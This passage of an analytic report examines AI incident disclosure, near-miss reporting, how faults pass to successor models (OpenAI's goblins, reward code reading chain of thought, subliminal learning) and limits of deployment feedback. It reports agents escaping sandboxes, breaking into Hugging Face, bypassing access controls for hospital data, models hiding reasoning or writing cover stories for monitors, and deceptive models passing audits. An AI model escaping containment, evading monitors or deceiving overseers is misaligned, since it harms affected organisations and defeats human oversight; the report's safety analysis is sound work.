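Suppose a company finds 30 incidents, outside researchers find ten, and six are on both lists. The estimated total is 50, and since the two lists together contain 34, about 16 incidents are on neither. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every incident is equally easy to find, but neither is true here. Companies look harder for the kinds of incident that outsiders have already reported, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Incidents that leave no public trace may never appear on the outsiders' list.

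Outsiders sometimes find failures that companies have not disclosed. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how they reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public. It is unclear which legal category the episode would have fallen under, since it involved no obvious security breach and little measurable harm.

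A register based on news reports rarely contains the training decision behind an event, because the journalist doesn't know it. Developers' own reports can include this information. OpenAI's list includes a model that got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. Forlini reports that the task's automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the behaviour. Other developers can use that detail to check whether their own graders examine how a model obtained its answer.

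### Should developers report near-misses?

A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near-misses usually outnumber serious incidents and often come before them, so reporting them could shorten the delay considerably. OpenAI's agents first got online without permission more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. A report at that point would have given OpenAI's leaders time to stop the tests, and it might have prompted Anthropic to check its transcripts in early June. Anthropic would then have found its April incident sooner and could have closed the gap in its partner's environment.

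Legal exposure is the most obvious reason for companies to hesitate to disclose failures. After OpenAI's disclosure, 15 state attorneys general told the company that it might have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week it published its technical report, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The authorities were entitled to investigate a break-in at another company, but their response could discourage other developers from disclosing near-misses that nobody else knows about.

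Aviation has a partial answer to this. In the United States, pilots and other staff can send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. A similar arrangement for AI could protect reports of near-misses and leave actual break-ins open to prosecution. It would be harder to run, because so few companies train frontier models that a reader could often guess which one had filed a report. NASA's system also lacks the data needed to calculate rates, and NASA warns users against inferring from the reports how common a problem is.

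Security concerns usually don't prevent a developer from reporting an incident at once, as long as it withholds the method until others have fixed the weakness. A detailed account of how a model got out of a test environment could help an attacker, or another model if the account ends up in training data, and the affected software companies need time to repair their products. But to start its search, Anthropic needed to know only that models in a supposedly sealed test had reached the internet and attacked a real company.

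The number of incidents is the harder problem. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in September. These included both failed and successful attempts, and some came from tests in which people were trying to make the models misbehave. Most had caused no known harm. Reading 20,000 incidents at an hour each would take one person about 11 years of full-time work.

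A count of 20,000 incidents means little without the number of test runs. It would be one incident in every ten runs if the companies had made 200,000 runs, and about one in 24,000 if they had made 481 million, the number of transcripts in Anthropic's wider search. The kind of test matters just as much. Mills reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, but the experiment used tasks that no model could solve without escaping.

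*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's new procedure for choosing which incidents to publish. Any employee can flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI publishes simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders. This should help observations like the one in late May reach someone with authority. But OpenAI still decides what is significant, and the deadlines start only after someone has noticed a problem.

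A developer would do better to write one full report for each new kind of behaviour and regularly publish counts of how often it recurs, since publishing every near-miss in full would bury the important ones. The counts would need to include the number of runs examined, the type of task, whether the attempt succeeded, and the dates when it happened and when someone noticed. With those figures, other developers could judge whether the behaviour was likely in their own models, and outsiders could see whether detection was getting faster. Someone independent would also have to check a sample of the underlying transcripts, because a company that searches less will report fewer near-misses and look safer. After the Hugging Face breach, The Decoder reported that METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour.

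## Successor models: failures that outlast the model in which they began

By the time a developer withdraws a faulty model or publishes a report about it, the next model may already have the same fault. Developers build new models partly out of old ones, and they often start training a successor before they fully understand its predecessor. Rolling back the deployed model does not fix a successor that is already in training.

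### How a fault passes to the next model

Reward signals are the most obvious way for a failure to pass from one model to its successors. If a signal meant to encourage warmth also rewards flattery, it will encourage flattery in every model trained with it, even one trained from scratch.

Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.8 partly on synthetic data from other models, and its July 2026 system card for Opus 5 describes the same practice. Early in training, Anthropic fine-tuned Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones in the same way, and the chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. A behavior can therefore persist through generations of models after the reward that created it is gone.

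Training runs share code as well. The same software may set up tasks, pass answers to the graders and calculate rewards for several models, so a bug in it affects every run until someone fixes it. Finally, a developer may start from an earlier model's weights and continue training. The new version then keeps whatever the old one learned, unless the extra training removes it.

A failure can pass to a successor model through a bad reward signal, data that earlier models have already written, or a bug in the code, and fixing one of these doesn't fix the others.

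### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model mostly used the words in metaphors. The increases did not look especially alarming, and OpenAI did not find the cause at that point.

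Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and both staff and users noticed. This time OpenAI looked at which conversations they appeared in. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The mentions would have been spread more evenly if the model had simply picked up an internet trend.

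The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of this. But mentions of goblins had increased from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

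OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins to people who had never chosen that personality. The company tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. In an invented example, mentions with the prompt might go from 100 to 300 per 100,000 responses while mentions without it go from two to nearly six. Reinforcement learning adjusts weights that the model uses in every conversation, so a habit rewarded under one prompt can also appear without it.

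Training data then spread the habit further. Some of the model's answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on them was more likely to mention goblins. That model's answers could then become examples too. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

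The evidence for the cause is strong but indirect. Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks call for more goblins. A more direct test would be to train a model without the Nerdy reward and count how often it still mentioned goblins, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Mentions of goblins were more common in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with the newer model.

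Staff noticed the model's mentions of goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice. It told the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

This fault was unusually easy to trace, because anyone could search for the word and most cases came from one labelled group of conversations, but tracing it still took OpenAI months. Slight overconfidence in a model would be harder to trace because no particular word marks it.

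### How many successors start with the fault

Suppose a developer takes L months to trace a fault to its cause and starts training a new model every T months. The number of successors that start training with the fault is then about:

L / T

If tracing a fault takes six months and a new model starts training every three, two successors will have the fault. If tracing takes less time than the interval between new models, the chance that one successor is affected is the tracing time divided by the interval. With a tracing time of one month and an interval of four, that chance is 25%.

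For the goblins, L was about four months if we count from the first clear sighting in November to the retirement of the Nerdy personality in mid-March. OpenAI doesn't publish the dates when it starts training models, so we estimate T from release dates. GPT-5.1 came out in November, and GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 followed by the end of April, which makes T about 1.4 months. The rule gives 4 / 1.4, or about three successors.

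That is roughly what happened, as far as outsiders can tell. OpenAI reports the problem in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 but gives no figures for the two models before them. The estimate is crude, because models with consecutive numbers may share much of their training. It is also probably too low, because the fault was in training before anyone used GPT-5.1. If we guess that OpenAI introduced the reward two months before the launch, L becomes six months and the rule gives about four successors, or all of them.

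Much of the delay came after OpenAI had detected the problem. The company counted mentions of goblins in November, and it might have found the link to the Nerdy personality then if it had split the count by personality. If it had traced the reward within two weeks of the first sighting, L / T would have been 0.36 from that point, giving the fault about a one-in-three chance of affecting another model. A lab that starts models twice as often has to trace faults twice as fast to keep the number of affected successors the same.

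The rule counts only models that start training before the developer finds the cause. A fault in the training data can last longer. Call the extra goblins, above the normal rate, the excess, and suppose each model passes on a fraction f of its excess to the next one through the text it writes. After n generations, the remaining share of the excess is:

fⁿ

If f is 0.5, the excess takes five generations to fall below 5% of its original size. If f is greater than 1, the habit grows even though the original reward is gone. Nobody has published a value of f for a real developer. The value would depend on how much of the training data came from older models and how well the developer filtered it.

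### A fault that use did not reveal

Unlike the goblins, an error that affected the training of several Claude models was invisible to users, because it involved the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

Monitors rely on a model's written reasoning, and a model that gets a lower reward for writing that it is going to cheat may learn to cheat without writing it down. Anthropic therefore generally keeps this reasoning away from the code that calculates rewards.

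In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning. Anthropic found that the error was confined to office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and maths problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Users were unlikely to notice this, since they would see nothing wrong with the answers. Monitoring could even have been misleading, because a model that reveals less in its reasoning sets off fewer alerts. GPT-6 Astra's low number of flags was hard to interpret for the same reason.

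Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The effect depends largely on how the reward code used the reasoning. Exposing the reasoning to a program that only checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total would make no difference. But in some cases the code included preference models, and the reasoning could have influenced their scores.

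The available tests don't settle the question. In SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret side task while a monitor watches. When reasoning at length, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error might have contributed to this increase, but so might the model's greater general ability. In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This is good evidence that the model was not hiding a code in its choice of words, but it doesn't show whether the model was leaving things out of its reasoning.

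#### What an inspection would have found

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that Anthropic could have avoided accidentally training against the chain of thought (CoT). It estimates that a few person-hours would have been enough to notice the error when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Someone could have read exactly what the reward code received for 100 random training episodes.

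The earlier formula for rare failures supports this. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The same inspection is much less likely to catch rarer errors. Redwood describes a separate error near the end of Opus 4.6's training that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples. Anthropic later reported that technical errors had exposed it in roughly 0.1% of episodes for Opus 4.8.

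| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | over 99.9% | 36 |
| 0.1% (Opus 4.8) | about 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the separate Opus 4.6 error) | about 1% | about 30,000 |

For the rarer errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test. The developer takes a finished episode, changes only the reasoning and reruns the reward code. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the code must have access to the reasoning. Redwood thinks it would take a couple of person-weeks to build a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks before training.

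These estimates are partly speculation about how Anthropic works, as Redwood acknowledges. The person reading the samples would also have to know that exposed reasoning was a problem. Exposed reasoning was not an obscure possibility, though the right inspection is easier to name in hindsight, since a training pipeline could have hundreds of other bugs. Anthropic had also exposed reasoning to the training process in Opus 4, apparently because the company had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this.

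The error affected at least four models before falling to 0.1% of episodes with Opus 4.8. Anthropic published its system card for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and disclosed the 8% error in April, in its risk report on Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 came out after that disclosure but still had the error in 7.8% of its episodes, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

Fixing the reward code does not undo what these models learned. If Anthropic trains later models on their transcripts, those models could learn to reason in the same way. Anthropic also filtered some of its fine-tuning transcripts with tools that could read the reasoning. It describes the error in the reward code as an accident, but not this filtering, which could also favour reasoning that looks harmless.

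Redwood doubts that the accidents are the main reason Claude models seem to reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. It suspects that reasoning and answering aren't sharply separate in the models, so training on the answers also affects the reasoning. If that is right, fixing the code would solve only a small part of the problem.

#### A similar error at OpenAI

OpenAI also found that it had accidentally let graders see models' reasoning. It discovered this by building an automatic detector and running it on past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The affected grader scored 1.5% of training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

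OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant to measure the effect and found no change in its score for how well a monitor can judge the model from its reasoning. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking, but that model's score also stayed fairly constant over the affected part of its training.

Redwood Research writes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. Its remaining worry is a narrow change that the score doesn't measure, such as a model no longer mentioning a misaligned goal that it used to mention once in a thousand episodes. Redwood tentatively estimates a 3% chance that something like this happened. It is also moderately concerned that such faults will be hard to remove later, because developers train new models heavily on the outputs of earlier, flawed ones.

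### Traits that pass through unrelated data

OpenAI could filter mentions of goblins out of its data because it knew which words to look for. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait from data that contains no visible sign of it. They called this subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open-weight models. They used a system prompt to tell a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the animal prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, and asked it about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each.

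In one version, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the student mentioned them in up to 50.4%. The figure reached 97.9% when a system prompt called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but only for a few animals in the open-weight model Qwen.

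#### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change δ to those weights. On any set of prompts, its outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step of size η changes the student's weights by:

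Δ = η JᵀJδ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is:

δ · Δ = η‖Jδ‖²

This can't be negative, so learning to imitate the teacher on numbers can't move the student away from the teacher's change, and will usually move it a little closer. The student may also become more like the teacher in other ways. The argument doesn't guarantee that the trait will transfer, and it holds only for small changes. It also fails if the two models started from different weights, because the same change to the weights would have different effects in each. Cloud and colleagues accordingly found no transfer between models with independent starting weights.

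#### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt it had seen in training.

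*Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models. Prompting also failed to transfer a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a very small model. They fine-tuned their teachers to prefer an animal, whereas Nief and colleagues only prompted theirs, which may partly explain the different result.

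They also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They trained control students on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows how often a student became more likely than every control student to name the animal, and how much its probability of doing so typically rose in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
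|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more runs beat the controls than chance would explain, so transfer does not require a shared base model, but it is much weaker without one. An update fine-tuned from the same base model is closest to the first row, while a successor with its own pre-training run is closer to the lower rows. Transfer in those rows is usually slight, although the largest rise between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order was 61 points.

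Part of the signal was simply how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with lists of random numbers in which each number appeared about as often as it had in the teacher's answers. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family of small models. A person reading the data would be very unlikely to notice that some numbers were slightly too common.

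The effect also appeared in on-policy distillation, an increasingly common post-training method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. A few hundred distinct samples, reused many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation, transfer fell sharply but not to zero.

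A small model's preference for wolves is very different from a dangerous habit in a frontier model. Developers probably face more risk from faults that are openly present in their data, as the goblins were. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, and real training data covers far more subjects than lists of numbers.

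A developer that wants to reuse a faulty model's outputs therefore can't rely on filtering alone. It could train one small student model on the filtered outputs and another on similar outputs from a model without the fault, then compare the two. That would take far less computing power than training a successor, but the developer would have to know about the fault first, and a small student might not pick up everything a large one would.

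## Arguments: what deployment feedback cannot teach in time

A developer can search its training data only for faults it knows about, and it often discovers those faults when people use the model. Critics of relying on deployment feedback accept that use reveals faults, but they argue that it may reveal the most dangerous ones too late or not at all.

### The case for learning from deployment

OpenAI argues in its statement on safety and alignment that theory alone can't predict every way a model may depart from what people intend, so developers have to test their systems in the real world. If capabilities grow in small steps, the company can learn something about the next model from each release, and society has time to adjust. After pausing its long-running model in 2026, OpenAI added that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, because test conditions never perfectly match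 real use.

Events have supported the point about tests. But the argument also requires that early failures do limited damage, that someone notices them, and that the lessons apply to later models.

Lessons from earlier models often apply to later ones. OpenAI's models behaved better in real use after they improved on evaluations based on past incidents. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall as simulating GPT-5.4's behavior, which suggests that many ordinary failures change slowly between releases. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

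It is less clear that early failures do limited damage. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot within days, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were in a test, so a more gradual public release would not have reduced the damage.

Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, also objects to the statement's burden of proof, which he says favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This matters because most evidence from deployment arrives after the decision to deploy. If a model's risks outweighed its benefits, however, OpenAI might limit it to trusted users, or release only tools and technologies that the model had developed. The statement leaves the hard tradeoffs to a separate document, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

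### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) accepts that in most technical fields people succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth argues that humanity probably survives if this process also works for AI, so catastrophe is most likely where it fails. He wants safety research to concentrate on those cases.

The argument doesn't establish how likely such failures are. It also doesn't imply that researchers should neglect problems that developers can iterate on, because researchers may make little progress where nobody can check the results. Better monitoring can also let developers iterate on problems where they previously couldn't.

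Some failures would be irreversible. If a model helps someone release a deadly virus, rolling back the model won't undo the release. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that researchers can't safely put an AI where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how relevant the results are.

The best reply is that a catastrophe may have many less harmful relatives. A developer has to get the critical case right the first time, but it can practise on the others. Suppose that there are on average r lesser failures for every catastrophe, that they occur in random order, and that the developer notices each lesser failure with probability s. The chance that it notices one before the first catastrophe is:

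rs / (rs + 1)

If r is 30 and the developer notices half of the lesser failures, the chance of a warning is 94%. If it notices one in 20, the chance is 60%. Nobody knows the real numbers. Even 94% is uncomfortably low when the failure can't be undone, and a warning helps only if someone acts on it. At OpenAI, an internal team knew for about eight weeks that agents were getting online without permission, and the break-in still happened.

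Wentworth also worries that developers will train away the signs of a problem without fixing it. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They fix some errors but stop reporting others, so the software fails silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has a similar effect, because it rewards any mistake that the people judging the answers tend to overlook.

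GPT-4o's flattery partly supports him. The A/B test missed it because the test relied on the same kind of user ratings as the training, though some staff had doubts and users soon complained. A reward signal hides a fault mainly from the people or metrics that supply the reward, so a developer can still find the fault with a check that played no part in training. This is why Anthropic tries to keep its audits separate from training.

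That reply is weaker when nobody understands the work well enough to check it. Wentworth compares this to a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says the ritual lets people see distant enemies, the lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right. A developer that asks one AI to review another's research could be in a similar position.

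Other harms develop too slowly for a short trial to detect. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did damage that became clear only after decades of widespread use. If chatbots gradually made people worse at deciding things for themselves, a month-long canary release would miss the harm, just as a laboratory test of leaded petrol would have.

Finally, some failures can't occur until a model is capable enough. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when a sandbox blocked them, so no amount of use could have shown what a more persistent model would do after an hour of looking for a way out. How much damage the first failure does depends partly on how far the new model's capabilities exceed the level at which the failure becomes possible. OpenAI expects progress to be gradual enough for the first failures to be manageable, but Wentworth lists a sudden jump in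 capabilities as one of the best-known ways for iteration to fail. OpenAI acknowledges that this disagreement shaped how people saw the release of ChatGPT, which some considered a setback for safety and others a chance to learn.

Developers don't always have to wait for such a failure to start naturally. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a model a history of reasoning and actions in which it has already begun trying to sabotage safety research, then tests what the model does next. AISI found no unprompted sabotage in the models it tested, but reported that the results of these continuation tests "warrant close attention".

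Not everyone who worries about alignment rejects iteration. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is optimistic about training away faults that are easy to detect, such as reward hacking, but allows that the real difficulty may lie elsewhere. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to Wentworth, considers whether developers could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it always does. Its author still thinks that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail. The disagreement is mostly about how many dangerous faults will be visible while developers can still correct them.

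### Good behaviour under scrutiny

A model might behave well only because it expects someone to be checking. Let m be the developer's suspicion, before a trial, that a model is seriously misaligned. Let a be the chance that an aligned model gets through the trial without a serious incident, and b the chance that a misaligned one does. After a clean trial, the suspicion becomes:

mb / [mb + (1 − m)a]

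The table uses an invented initial suspicion of 5% and assumes that an aligned model has a 90% chance of a clean trial.

| Chance that a misaligned model has a clean trial | Suspicion after a clean trial |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 5.0% |
| 99% | 5.5% |

A clean trial is good evidence against a careless misaligned model, but no evidence against one that is as likely as an aligned model to behave well. In the last row, suspicion of misalignment rises slightly, because an aligned model sometimes makes an honest mistake and a very careful deceiver hardly ever makes any.

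A longer trial may not expose a deceptive model. The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often the model fails under the conditions of the trial, but a deceptive model would fail under different conditions. A canary release has some advantage, because its users are ordinary people and the model may be unable to tell that the rollout is limited. But even without knowing which stage it is in, the model could behave well whenever it has little to gain from misbehaving, as in an early stage with few tools and little access.

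The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist read Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Opus 4 and questioned whether the company would have observed anything different if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that the model was dangerous, but very little of that doubt came from evidence in the assessment.

In 2026, Redwood Research made a similar criticism of Anthropic's risk update on Mythos Preview. Anthropic had concluded that the model had no unknown propensities that would increase the risk, partly because it believed its assessment would probably have detected coherent misaligned goals. Redwood disputed that the assessment was that reliable.

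There are good reasons to doubt that audits and monitoring will catch a misbehaving model. Anthropic's audit failed to detect a model that the company had deliberately trained to sabotage code under certain conditions. In a later study that used simulated deployments, Anthropic chose transcripts in which the model did not mention being tested, but warned that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for monitors.

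One reply is that Mythos Preview's known misconduct looked like overeagerness to finish tasks, which Anthropic did not think significantly increased the risk of serious harm. It would also be odd for a model to hide a long-term plan perfectly while getting caught in small deceptions. This argument has some force, but it weakens if developers keep training away the deceptions they catch, because the remaining ones will be harder to detect.

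The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, thinks a misaligned model could pass all of Anthropic's evaluations with fairly simple strategies if it learned them in training without anyone noticing. He is still confident that Anthropic is right about Mythos Preview. Redwood also does not consider current assessments critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the tests find. This argument, like METR's in October, will be less reassuring as models become more capable.

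Anthropic also had several kinds of evidence. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that such evidence is hard to combine when the pieces are correlated. Suppose a misaligned model has a one-in-three chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all five about 0.4% of the time. If there is also a 20% chance that it recognises all five as tests and behaves perfectly, it passes them all about 20% of the time. Adding another twenty tests with the same weakness would barely lower that figure.

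A developer needs evidence that does not depend on how the model chooses to behave. Interpretability can provide some of it, as can records from early in training, before the model has learned to hide anything. Neither source is reliable enough yet to settle the question alone.

### When training decisions outpace feedback

Even when people can detect a fault, they may be too slow. If automated researchers make k training decisions a day and feedback takes d days, the number of decisions whose effects nobody knows yet is about:

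k × d

The number of training decisions whose effects are still unknown is the number made per day multiplied by the days feedback takes to arrive. If a developer makes five decisions a day and feedback takes 30 days, the effects of 150 decisions are unknown at any time. If each decision independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the 150 is harmful.

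AI can also speed up the feedback, but only part of it. Suppose 20 of the 30 days are spent waiting for people to use the model and for failures to occur, and the other 10 are spent analysing and correcting those failures.

| Scenario | Decisions a day | Days of feedback | Decisions with unknown effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| Decisions four times as fast | 20 | 30 | 600 |
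| Analysis and correction also four times as fast | 20 | 22.5 | 450 |
| Instant analysis and correction | 20 | 20 | 400 |

So even with perfect analysis, the lab has more than twice as many unresolved decisions as before. A fault is even harder to trace if it comes from two changes acting together, as may have happened with GPT-4o. There are about 11,000 possible pairs among 150 decisions and about 180,000 among 600.

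One objection is that a lab learns the effects of most decisions quickly. If a change makes training crash, for example, the lab doesn't need a month of public use to find out. If tests settle 90% of the 20 daily decisions within a day and the rest take 30 days, only 78 decisions are unresolved at any time, instead of 600. The lab should use the average delay for d and work hardest on the decisions that take longest to settle. It also has to be right about which decisions its tests have settled, and OpenAI was wrong when it thought it had settled each of the changes in the GPT-4o update.

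Outsiders cannot easily tell how many of these decisions AI makes, or how quickly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

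That level of involvement probably limits k, but it doesn't shorten d. A person who steers a change knows what it is for, but may have no idea how it will affect the model's behaviour with the public. The other 12% of code changes could also matter a lot if a lab makes thousands of them.

Google DeepMind's chief has since called AI's help a major factor in the lab's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing research. Making better decisions can speed up progress as much as making more of them, so k may not have doubled.

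#### What would slow the build-up

A lab could make fewer changes at once. If it wants no more than 150 decisions awaiting feedback, and feedback takes 30 days, it can make only five a day, however many its automated researchers propose. A competitor with no such limit could make 20 a day. The lab would fall behind less if it applied the limit only to changes whose effects it can't test quickly, such as a new reward signal based on users' approval.

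Another option is to keep a comparison model without the recent changes. If a fault appears in the new model but not in the old one, one or more of the changes between them probably caused it. If the lab saved versions in between, it can test the middle one to rule out half of the changes, then repeat. Eight comparisons are enough to find one faulty change among 150, because 2⁸ is 256. But the lab has to store and run the older versions, and train any that it didn't save. The search also works only if the fault stays in every later version and is common enough to measure reliably. For a fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations, each comparison could take months.

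Finally, the lab could wait between stages and start the next round of training only after it has feedback on the last one. This also reduces the number of successors that inherit a fault, but it delays useful improvements and gives competitors time to catch up. Mills reports that OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and that Anthropic delayed pre-training for a recent model to improve security. Waiting helps only if people use the model in new ways in the meantime, since the lab would learn very little about lonely teenagers from thirty days of the same programmers doing the same work.

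### Does staging add much to other safeguards?

The forum post *Staged release* questions whether the wait is worthwhile. It argues that few releases advance capabilities much, and that staging "seems superfluous" if a lab finds dangerous capabilities before release, leaves a safety margin, resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and monitors for misuse. Its author had the impression that no lab did all of this very well, which makes staging more important.

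The earlier example of a common failure shows when this is right. In that example, a 1% canary reduced failures from 30,000 to 300 while the developer reacted. If other safeguards stop 99% of these failures, a full release leads to 300 and the canary to three. The canary then prevents 297 failures instead of 29,700, but the wait is just as long.

However, the developer may be wrong about its safeguards. If the safeguards stop only half of the harm, a full release causes 15,000 failures and a canary release causes 150. A canary release is one of the few ways to test the safeguards under real conditions before everyone has the model.

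The post is about misuse, and strong safeguards against misuse don't reveal what a training decision did. A filter that blocks instructions for making weapons won't show that the model has become too agreeable. A commenter adds that staging matters most when a model can do much more than its predecessors, or when the company might publish the weights, a step it can't undo.

The post also assumes that models have not yet shown signs of dangerous capabilities, an assumption that has been out of date since at least Mythos Preview.

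### Keeping the strongest models internal

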